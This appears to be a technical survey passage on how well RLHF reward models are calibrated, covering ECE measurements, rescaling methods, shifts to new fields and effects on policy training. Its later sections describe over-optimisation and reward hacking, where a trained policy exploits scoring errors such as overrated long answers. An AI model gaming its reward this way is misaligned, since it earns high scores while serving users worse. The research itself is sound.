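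One label per pair is enough to estimate the ECE if there are many pairs. But single labels show only the average outcome among pairs with similar predictions, so opposite errors on different kinds of pairs can cancel, as they did for the AI judge described earlier. Detecting such errors requires several labels per pair or a known feature that distinguishes the kinds of pairs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction for classifiers, between data with one class label per item and data with the full distribution of human annotations. Combining several labels into a majority verdict doesn't help, because majority verdicts are more one-sided than individual choices and make a calibrated model look underconfident.

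Many reward model benchmarks label which response is correct, not how often people prefer it. If people prefer the correct answer in 70% of comparisons, a model that gives it a 70% chance of being preferred is calibrated to their preferences. On a benchmark that always labels the correct answer as the winner, the same model has an ECE of 0.3. A developer may well want the probability that a response is correct, but a low ECE on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the model's preference probabilities are calibrated.

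### From pairs to rankings

A developer who picks the best of several responses relies on more than pairwise probabilities. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for complete rankings and for parts of them. The strictest notion, full-rank calibration, takes all prompts for which a model predicts the same probabilities for every possible ranking and requires each ranking to occur as often as predicted. The weaker notions check less:

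| Notion | What must match the observed frequencies |
|---|---|
| Full-rank | The probabilities of all complete rankings together |
| Rankwise | The probability of one complete ranking at a time |
| Sub-k | The order of any k responses, ignoring the others |
| Top-k | Which responses take the first k places, and in what order |

Sub-2 calibration is the pairwise calibration discussed so far, and top-1 calibration concerns only which response is best. Thies and colleagues prove that full-rank calibration implies all the others. Pairwise calibration doesn't imply full-rank calibration, and in general neither sub-k nor top-k calibration implies the other. Rankwise calibration is weak because opposite errors can cancel across prompts for which the model predicts the same probability for a given ranking.

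Their counterexample for pairwise calibration has three responses and raters who produce all six rankings equally often:

| Ranking | True probability | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The model correctly predicts an even split on every pair. But it gives the ranking A, B, C twice its true probability, and its probabilities for the rankings that start with B add up to a one in six chance that B is the favourite, when the true chance is one in three.

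A standard reward model can't make this mistake. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several responses, gives response i a probability of exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) of being the best, then applies the same rule to the remaining responses. If every pair is evenly split, all scores are equal, so all six rankings are equally likely. But a reward model can make the reverse mistake. If raters' rankings followed the right-hand column, a model with equal scores would be calibrated on every pair but would predict twice B's actual chance of being the favourite.

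Thies and colleagues also measured calibration on rankings of political parties and films. Training a separate classifier for each pair gave the best pairwise calibration, but converting those predictions into one strength per item made calibration poor, which illustrates the drawback of a single score described in the previous section. They warn that the ECE is uninformative for long lists. Fifteen films have more than a trillion possible rankings, so every predicted probability is close to zero and so is the ECE, however bad the model is. They recommend starting with pairs and treating a pairwise ECE above about 0.1 as proof that longer rankings are uncalibrated too.

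### Reward models on RewardBench 2

For reward models, Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct. They tested the models on its leaderboard that developers had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They computed each response's Plackett–Luce probability of being the best, pooled the predictions for all four positions and measured the ECE with ten bins of equal width. (The paper's appendix prints the probability formula without the exponentials. With negative scores that version could give probabilities below zero, so it is probably a misprint.)

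Models with a lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy, but the two rankings didn't match perfectly. The link was strongest in the benchmark's safety category and in its "focus" category, which tests whether a response addresses the question. It was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is less informative on those tasks because one small error can make a whole answer wrong.

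Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome. If two models are 90% confident in their top choices, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%, their calibration errors are at least 5 and 20 points. At the same confidence, better accuracy therefore lowers the minimum error, even if the more accurate model's confidence is no better a guide to which choices are wrong.

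Pooling the four positions also makes the ECE smaller than it would be for top choices alone. If a model always overstates its top response's chance of being correct by 10 percentage points, it understates the other three by 10 points in total, or about 3.3 points each on average. The pooled error is about 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 5 points. Because the labels mark correct answers, the experiment measures whether the scores predict correctness, not how widely people share a preference.

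### Other published measurements

The most direct early test, in Anthropic's 2022 study of its helpful and harmless assistants, used real raters' choices. The researchers held out 35% of the comparisons to get better statistics on calibration. They plotted how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scored reply at each score gap Δ, and compared the result with σ(Δ). Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers didn't rescale the scores, so ordinary training with the Bradley–Terry loss can produce accurate preference probabilities. This result applies to new pairs from the same data collection, in which the crowdworkers had expressed more than the weakest preference.

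More recent papers report low ECE for quite different quantities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a model that predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9, and measures how well that distribution identifies a response as bad, normal or good. GPT-4o and human reviewers verified the correct labels for the RewardBench responses.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
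| Baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal model trained with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The paper identifies the baseline only as Qwen-2.5-32B, so it may be the language model before any reward training. The best model was also trained on labels for the same three tiers. If both models were overconfident in every bin, each one's average confidence would equal its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 96% for both, and the difference in ECE would come entirely from accuracy. The figures are impressive for sorting responses into tiers, but they don't measure how well the model predicts the outcome of a comparison.

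Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained reward models on 186,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using each user's next message as a sign of how satisfied they were. They tested calibration on RM-Bench, where a model must choose the better of two responses. They used half of the benchmark's "normal" pairs to fit a curve that converts score gaps into confidence, then measured the ECE on the other half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, but they don't say whether they also fitted a curve for ArmoRM.

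This figure is hard to credit to the reward model, because the fitted curve alone could produce it. The larger model's accuracy on RM-Bench was about 78%, so a curve that assigned 78% confidence to every choice would also have an ECE near zero. A second test gives better evidence that the gaps carry information. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy rose to 87%.

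*RewardUQ* trained reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. On RewardBench, every uncertainty method had an ECE below 0.1 at both sizes. However, *RewardUQ* discarded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 during tuning, so these models were selected partly for calibration.

| Source | Test labels | Probability tested | Curve fitted first? | Result |
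|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 study | Crowdworkers' choices | That the higher-scored reply wins | No | Close to σ(Δ) |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Verified quality tiers | That a response belongs to a tier | No curve described | ECE 5.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Benchmark verdicts | That the higher-scored response is better | Yes | ECE 2.8% |
| *RewardUQ* | Benchmark verdicts | That the first response wins, in both orders | No | ECE below 10% |

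A model with an ECE of 2.8% in this table is therefore not necessarily better calibrated than one with 5.2%. A fair comparison would test both models on the same pairs, with the same raters' choices and the same bins, and would fit curves for both or neither. Only Anthropic's study tested predictions against the choices of individual raters.

### Rescaling after training

Developers can correct a consistent tendency towards over- or underconfidence without retraining the network. They use labels held out from training to fit a curve that converts score gaps into probabilities. Three types of curve are common.

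| Method | Probability for a gap Δ | Order of the gaps | One half at a gap of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(Δ/T), with T above 0 | Preserved | Always |
| Platt scaling | σ(aΔ + b) | Preserved if a is above 0 | Only if b = 0 |
| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting staircase that never falls | Ties within each step | If fitted to both orders |

Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature T. For the model in the opening example, the log loss is lowest when T is about 1.6. The predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 then become 0.80 and 0.56, close to the observed 0.80 and 0.55. The ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.01. The accuracy stays at 65% because no gap changes sign.

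Platt scaling adds a constant b, but the probabilities for the two orders of a pair must add up to 1, and they don't if b is nonzero. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a score gap of zero, the curve gives each response a 62% chance of beating the other. Fitting the curve to every pair in both orders gives b = 0, which reduces Platt scaling to temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The constant makes sense when the curve predicts whether the higher-scored response is correct, which is how Peng and colleagues appear to have used it.

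Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. If pairs with a gap of 1.0 have a higher observed frequency than pairs with a gap of 1.2, the method assigns both the same probability, so its output no longer shows which pair is clearer. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing curve leaves the ranking of predictions unchanged. In their experiments, the ranking changed only because of isotonic ties and Platt curves that had become almost flat, which happened in 20% of fits.

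A flexible curve is useful when the training loss has distorted the gaps unevenly. With a margin of 1, as calculated earlier, applying σ to a perfectly trained model's gaps gives 0.68, 0.86 and 0.96 for pairs with true probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. A temperature of about 1.6 changes these to 0.61, 0.75 and 0.87. Isotonic regression could recover all three true probabilities with enough labels, but would fit noise with only a few.

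### New kinds of responses

A fitted curve describes the population its labeled pairs came from. The same reward gap may correspond to a different level of agreement if the responses come from a new language model or the prompts from a new field. For example, a gap of 1 might reflect a clear factual error in one population and a difference in formatting in another.

Without new labels, no method can rule this out. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that carries over to preferences. Suppose every new pair looks the same to the developer, and raters choose the first response either 25% or 75% of the time. The responses and scores are identical in both cases, so any method must return the same probability, which is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

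To measure the problem in practice, they asked language models to judge answers in eight fields, including mathematics, code and summarisation, and to state the probability that each answer was correct. For each transfer, they fitted a curve in one field and tested it in another. The main experiment covered 448 transfers, using eight open models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the table, a transfer counts as worse if the curve raised the Brier score.

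| Curve and source of its labels | Average ECE | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curve | 0.39 | – | – |
| Temperature, one other field | 0.28 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, one other field | 0.37 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, one other field | 0.35 | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, all other fields | 0.27 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new field | 0.25 | −0.171 | 9% |

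Temperature scaling transferred best, probably because a single number is harder to overfit with only 24 labels. Platt scaling did harm more often with better judges. Among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose original probabilities were the best in the study, a transferred Platt curve worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted to 16 labels from the new field improved it by the same amount.

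The ECE figures should be read with caution because each test used 24 answers in four bins. With six answers per bin, even a perfectly calibrated judge with predictions near one half would have an ECE of about 0.16. The Brier scores are more reliable and support the same conclusion.

Another possible remedy is to reweight the old labels, so that examples of a kind of answer that is rare in the old data but common in the new field count for more. Afrin and Shihab prove that this works if the chance of each outcome for a given answer hasn't changed and the old data cover everything in the new data. It worked as expected in their artificial tests, but made no difference between real fields, because the texts barely overlapped and there were no suitable old examples to reweight. A developer would face the same obstacle if their language model started writing in a style absent from the old comparisons.

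Some correction curves do transfer to new problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) studies models that score partial solutions to mathematics problems by their chance of leading to a correct answer. It fits a correction on one set of problems and tests it on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The correction reduced calibration error overall, most of all on solutions written by the weakest language models, but it did not reduce error where the original scores were already well calibrated.

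Both studies predict correctness or success, so they are only indirect evidence about preference probabilities. Unlike correctness, preferences can also shift with a new group of raters, who may have different tastes. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* points out that earlier research on calibration under shift had examined changes in the inputs, not in how people label them. A curve fitted to crowdworkers' choices could be wrong for doctors judging the same pairs of medical answers, and detecting the error would require labels from doctors.

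### Correcting scores with Chatbot Arena win rates

A curve that depends only on the score gap can't correct errors that depend on which model wrote the response. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found such errors by comparing reward models' scores with chatbots' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Scores rose with the ratings overall, but some small preference-trained models scored higher than much stronger ones. The clearest case was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO.

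CHARM adds a constant δ to the score of every response from the overvalued model. It sets δ so that σ(Δ + δ), averaged over pairs of responses from that model and a reference model to the same prompts, equals the win rate implied by their Elo ratings. For example, if σ(Δ) averages 0.75 but the ratings imply a win rate of 40%, δ must be negative. In ordinary use, a reward model's input doesn't identify the chatbot that wrote the response, so the constant can't be added directly. Zhu and colleagues instead use the shifted scores to relabel 20,000 pairs of responses and continue training the reward model on them.

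Of the five reward models corrected in this way, the one with the largest mismatch, from the Skywork series, improved from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench and by 5.2 points on the benchmark's chat questions. The same extra training with unshifted scores added only 0.1 points to the average, so the gain came from the correction. The model with the smallest mismatch became slightly worse.

"Calibrating" here means matching one average win rate, which is much weaker than calibration in the sense used so far. The average prediction can equal the average outcome even when most individual predictions are wrong. For example, a model might give the first response a 40% chance of winning in every pair, while raters unanimously prefer the first response in 40% of pairs and the second in the other 60%. Zhu and colleagues report only ranking accuracy and agreement with Elo-based win rates, so it is unclear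 whether the predicted probability for each pair improved.

The correction also changed which styles won more often in the training labels. Responses with emojis won 2.4 times as often as they lost before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often afterwards. The Elo ratings show that people ranked the overvalued model lower than the reward model did, but they don't show how much of the difference was due to emojis.

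## When does miscalibration affect the model trained on the reward?

Some methods of training a language model on a reward model's scores use only the order of the scores, so gaps of the wrong size do no harm. Other methods also use the size of the gaps, so miscalibration can change what the language model learns to write.

### Picking the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores for that prompt leaves the choice of response unchanged, even if it distorts the predicted probabilities.

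In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. Sun and colleagues consider order consistency sufficient for this kind of use. Rescaling the scores after training therefore can't improve the result. The probabilities matter only if the developer also uses them for something else, such as to stop sampling once a response has a 90% chance of beating a standard answer.

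### Training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

The derivation of DPO showed that the policy that maximizes the usual RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). If two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by Δ, this policy's odds of writing the higher-reward response instead of the other are exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.5 and a gap of 1.5, the odds are exp(3), or about 20 to 1. Doubling the gap raises them to exp(6), or about 400 to 1, even though the reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order.

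If every score gap is twice as large as it should be, doubling β restores the odds of 20 to 1. Temperature scaling has the same effect, since dividing all scores by 1.6 and training with β = 0.5 has the same optimum as training on the original scores with β = 0.8. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best may thus correct uniform overconfidence without measuring it.

A distortion that varies by prompt is harder to remove. Suppose the correct gap is 1.5 on both a coding prompt and a poetry prompt, but the reward model gives 1.5 on the coding prompt and 3 on the poetry prompt. With β = 0.5, the odds are 20 to 1 on the coding prompt and 400 to 1 on the poetry prompt. With β = 1, they are about 4.5 to 1 and 20 to 1. Neither a single β nor a calibration curve that depends only on the gap gives 20 to 1 on both.

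Distortions within a prompt also remain. With a margin of 1 in the training loss, the reward gap that minimizes the expected loss is 0.73 instead of 0.41 for a pair with η = 0.6, and 3.1 instead of 2.2 for a pair with η = 0.9. No single β corrects both, because the first pair would require multiplying β by 1.8 and the second by 1.4.

| Change to the scores | Effect on best-of-n | Effect on the optimum of penalised training |
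|---|---|---|
| A constant added for each prompt | None | None |
| All gaps multiplied by one number | None | Same as changing β |
| Gaps multiplied by a number that varies by prompt | None | Policy moves too far on some prompts or too little on others |
| A curve that stretches some gaps more than others | None | Odds between responses change |

Some training algorithms, such as the common GRPO, remove part of this problem. GRPO scores a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling all the scores for one prompt then has no effect. But the division also erases real differences between prompts, so a group of nearly equal responses can influence training as much as a group in which some are much better than others.

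### A calibrated gap may still be too large to reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out a problem that remains even with perfect calibration. Suppose raters prefer one response to a good reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores differ by 2.3. With a penalty of 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by 10, although a person would barely notice the difference between the two.

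A low ECE is weak assurance for this kind of training. If a model predicts 99.9% when the true probability is 99%, the calibration error is less than one percentage point, but the policy's odds are wrong by a factor of 10, or by a factor of 100 at β = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues start from a different goal, which is to make "good" responses more likely, and define a good response as one that raters would prefer to the reference answer. To multiply each response's probability by its chance of being good, the reward must be the logarithm of that chance:

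u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of the reference answer. For the two responses above, the odds now change by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Subtracting r_ref is essential because the arbitrary level of the scores on each prompt, which cancels from a gap, would not cancel from the curve log σ.

The transformation also helps when a developer adds scores from two reward models. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another wins 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The sums of their raw scores are equal. The transformed scores are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities, and the product is 1.8 times as high for the balanced response. If the two judgements are independent, this product is the chance of being good on both counts. Calibration matters more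 here than with a single reward model. If one model's gaps are twice as large as they should be, changing β can't correct the error because it rescales both models together.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used them to train a version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile among responses from the starting policy. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from that policy, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. It also led to fewer answers that were formatted as lists or told users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and applying log σ without subtracting it hurt performance.

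Both rewards rank the responses to any given prompt identically, so the improvement must come from the spacing of the scores. Both versions start from the same predicted probabilities, and the transformation changes how training uses them, so the improvement doesn't show that better calibration helps.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a similar reward, the average of σ(r − r_ref) over several reference responses. This average is the predicted probability that the response beats a reference response, so it can't exceed 1 however high the raw score rises. Both methods rely on σ giving roughly the right probability near the reference.

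### A third meaning of "calibrated"

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" in another sense. It samples responses to the same prompt from the reference policy and replaces a response's score with the fraction of those samples that it outscores, counting ties as half. A response that scores higher than 90 of 100 samples gets 0.9. This preserves the order of the responses, and the result is the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the original scores. It therefore removes any such rescaling, even if the rescaling varies by prompt.

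The drawback is that ranks also discard the size of the gaps between the original rewards. If β is 0.1 and training uses the ranks directly, a response at the 90th percentile gains odds of exp(4), or about 55 to 1, over an equally common one at the median. These odds are the same whether raters would prefer the first response 95% of the time or 52%. A reward calibrated in this sense can therefore be badly miscalibrated as a prediction of preferences.

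Balashankar and colleagues report that reward models are typically miscalibrated, based on 100 responses to each of ten prompts. Their test compares scores with ranks, so a model passes only if its scores are evenly spread. A model with perfect preference probabilities would fail if most responses were average and only a few were very good or very bad.

The method adds a second step for policies that will later be used with best-of-n sampling, applying a steep curve to the ranks, such as exp(10u) for a rank u, so that training concentrates on producing occasional excellent responses. A different curve concentrates training on avoiding the worst responses, to protect against an attacker who samples several and picks the most harmful. The spacing of rewards during training therefore affects which policy is best to sample from, even if the final selection uses only their order.

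The experiments used PaLM 2 models, 100 reference samples per prompt, and a larger model as the judge, which agreed with human labels about 77% of the time. Compared with the best existing method, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarisation, and worst-of-4 win rates were up to 5% higher for harmlessness. Without a selection step, ranks alone improved results on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched existing methods on summarisation.

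The paper also reports that calibrated reward models ordered pairs more accurately after the researchers planted misleading phrases in the training data. It is hard to attribute this result to the ranks themselves, because the paper proves that they never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt.

### Why accuracy alone does not make a good teacher

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and Razin and colleagues show that training can be very slow when they are close together. Policy-gradient methods, which most RLHF uses, raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the rest. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, these updates are small. Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses.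 They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten, however accurate the ranking is.

They tested this on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on labels from ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the order of the scores but put them closer together. They normalised all scores to a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of the true reward.

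| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward did worse than one of the trained reward models. After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the deliberately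 compressed one strongly influences them.

High reward variance isn't good in itself. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but its ranking was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. With longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

High variance is also different from good calibration. Before any normalisation, an overconfident reward model has larger gaps between rewards than a calibrated one that ranks responses in the same order, so it may train the policy faster. The experiment with the compressed reward shows that spacing matters when accuracy is fixed, but not that the best spacing matches preference probabilities.

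### Over-optimisation

Training moves the policy away from the responses on which researchers measured calibration and towards responses with unusually high scores. Some of those scores are high because the responses are good, and others because the reward model is wrong. The reward model's prediction quality therefore differs between the original responses and the trained policy's responses, a difference that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward-model generalisation gap.

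Suppose the reference policy produces 100 equally good responses equally often, and the reward model scores 99 of them correctly but scores the last one 3 points too high, perhaps because it is long. Only about 2% of random pairs compare that response with another. On those pairs, the reward model predicts a 95% chance that the overrated response is preferred, when the true chance is 50%, so the ECE over all pairs is about 0.01. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies the overrated response's weight by exp(6), and the policy then produces it 80% of the time. On pairs of responses from the new policy, the ECE is about 0.14. If the overrated response were worse than the others, training would make the policy worse while raising its average score.

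Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. The overrated response appears among 16 samples 15% of the time and among 100 samples 63% of the time, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. The cause is a ranking error, so applying an increasing calibration curve to the rewards cannot fix it.

The early evidence came from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who in 2023 used one reward model in place of human raters and optimised against another trained on its labels. The true reward first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how this depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the reward model. They derive a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

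√min(log M, K),

where K is the divergence allowed. A larger K is useful only until it reaches about log M, and beyond that point the policy risks exploiting errors. More data helps slowly. Once data is the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles log M and raises the limit by only about 41%.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, though for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The law held for best-of-n selection and for the exp(r/β) formula, and for labels with and without simulated disagreement. Since best-of-n doesn't depend on the size of reward gaps, miscalibration can't be the whole explanation for over-optimisation. The experiments reweighted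 or selected existing responses and did not train a policy, so the results don't include errors that arise during training.

Two studies that did train policies found a similar divergence. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which scored medical answers against lists of criteria, the true score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and answers grew by 87 words on average. A rise and then a fall in true reward is common, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which the true reward can also improve throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

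Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses addresses the cause more directly than a correction fitted before training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Calibration can persist through a limited amount of training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a larger judge model's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. They had fitted the judge's calibration curve to answers from four other language models. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the trained model's accuracy, with no sign of growing inflation.

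### Does better calibration produce better models?

The same study comes closest to a direct test. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. One had a specially trained output layer, while the other used ordinary next-word probabilities. Everything else about the policy's training was the same.

| Reward | ECE during training | Policy's accuracy on 500 test problems |
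|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Judge using next-word probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge with trained output layer | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and there was only one training run per judge. The better-calibrated judge also ranked answers better. When only one of eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other judge. Even a clear difference between the policies could have come from better ranking rather than better calibration. The rewards were for correctness rather than human preference, and the researchers' own company built the better-calibrated judge.

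Another experiment used only problems that the starting policy usually failed. The judge's estimated probability of correctness averaged 28% on these problems, while 17% of answers were correct. The trained policy scored 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% when trained on the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, although the difference was not statistically significant. Overconfidence alone doesn't fully explain it, because their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any amount added equally to every answer. The gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers matters more. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and incorrect ones 0.41, partly because the reward was designed to give partial credit for sound early steps.

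None of these experiments separates the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. Wang, Balashankar, Razin and their respective colleagues all changed the spacing of scores while preserving their order, but none tested whether the spacing that best matched raters' choices produced the best policy. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a training method that uses the size of rewards and warns that this makes it more sensitive to calibration than methods based on order, but leaves testing this to future work. Thies and colleagues also leave the downstream effects of miscalibration to later research.

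A suitable experiment would start with one reward model that is well calibrated on the policy's own responses. Researchers could widen its reward gaps on some prompts and shrink them on others without changing its accuracy on any pair. They would then train several policies on each version of the model, tuning β separately for each version, and have people compare the results. Without this tuning, a difference in the overall scale of the rewards could be mistaken for an effect of calibration.
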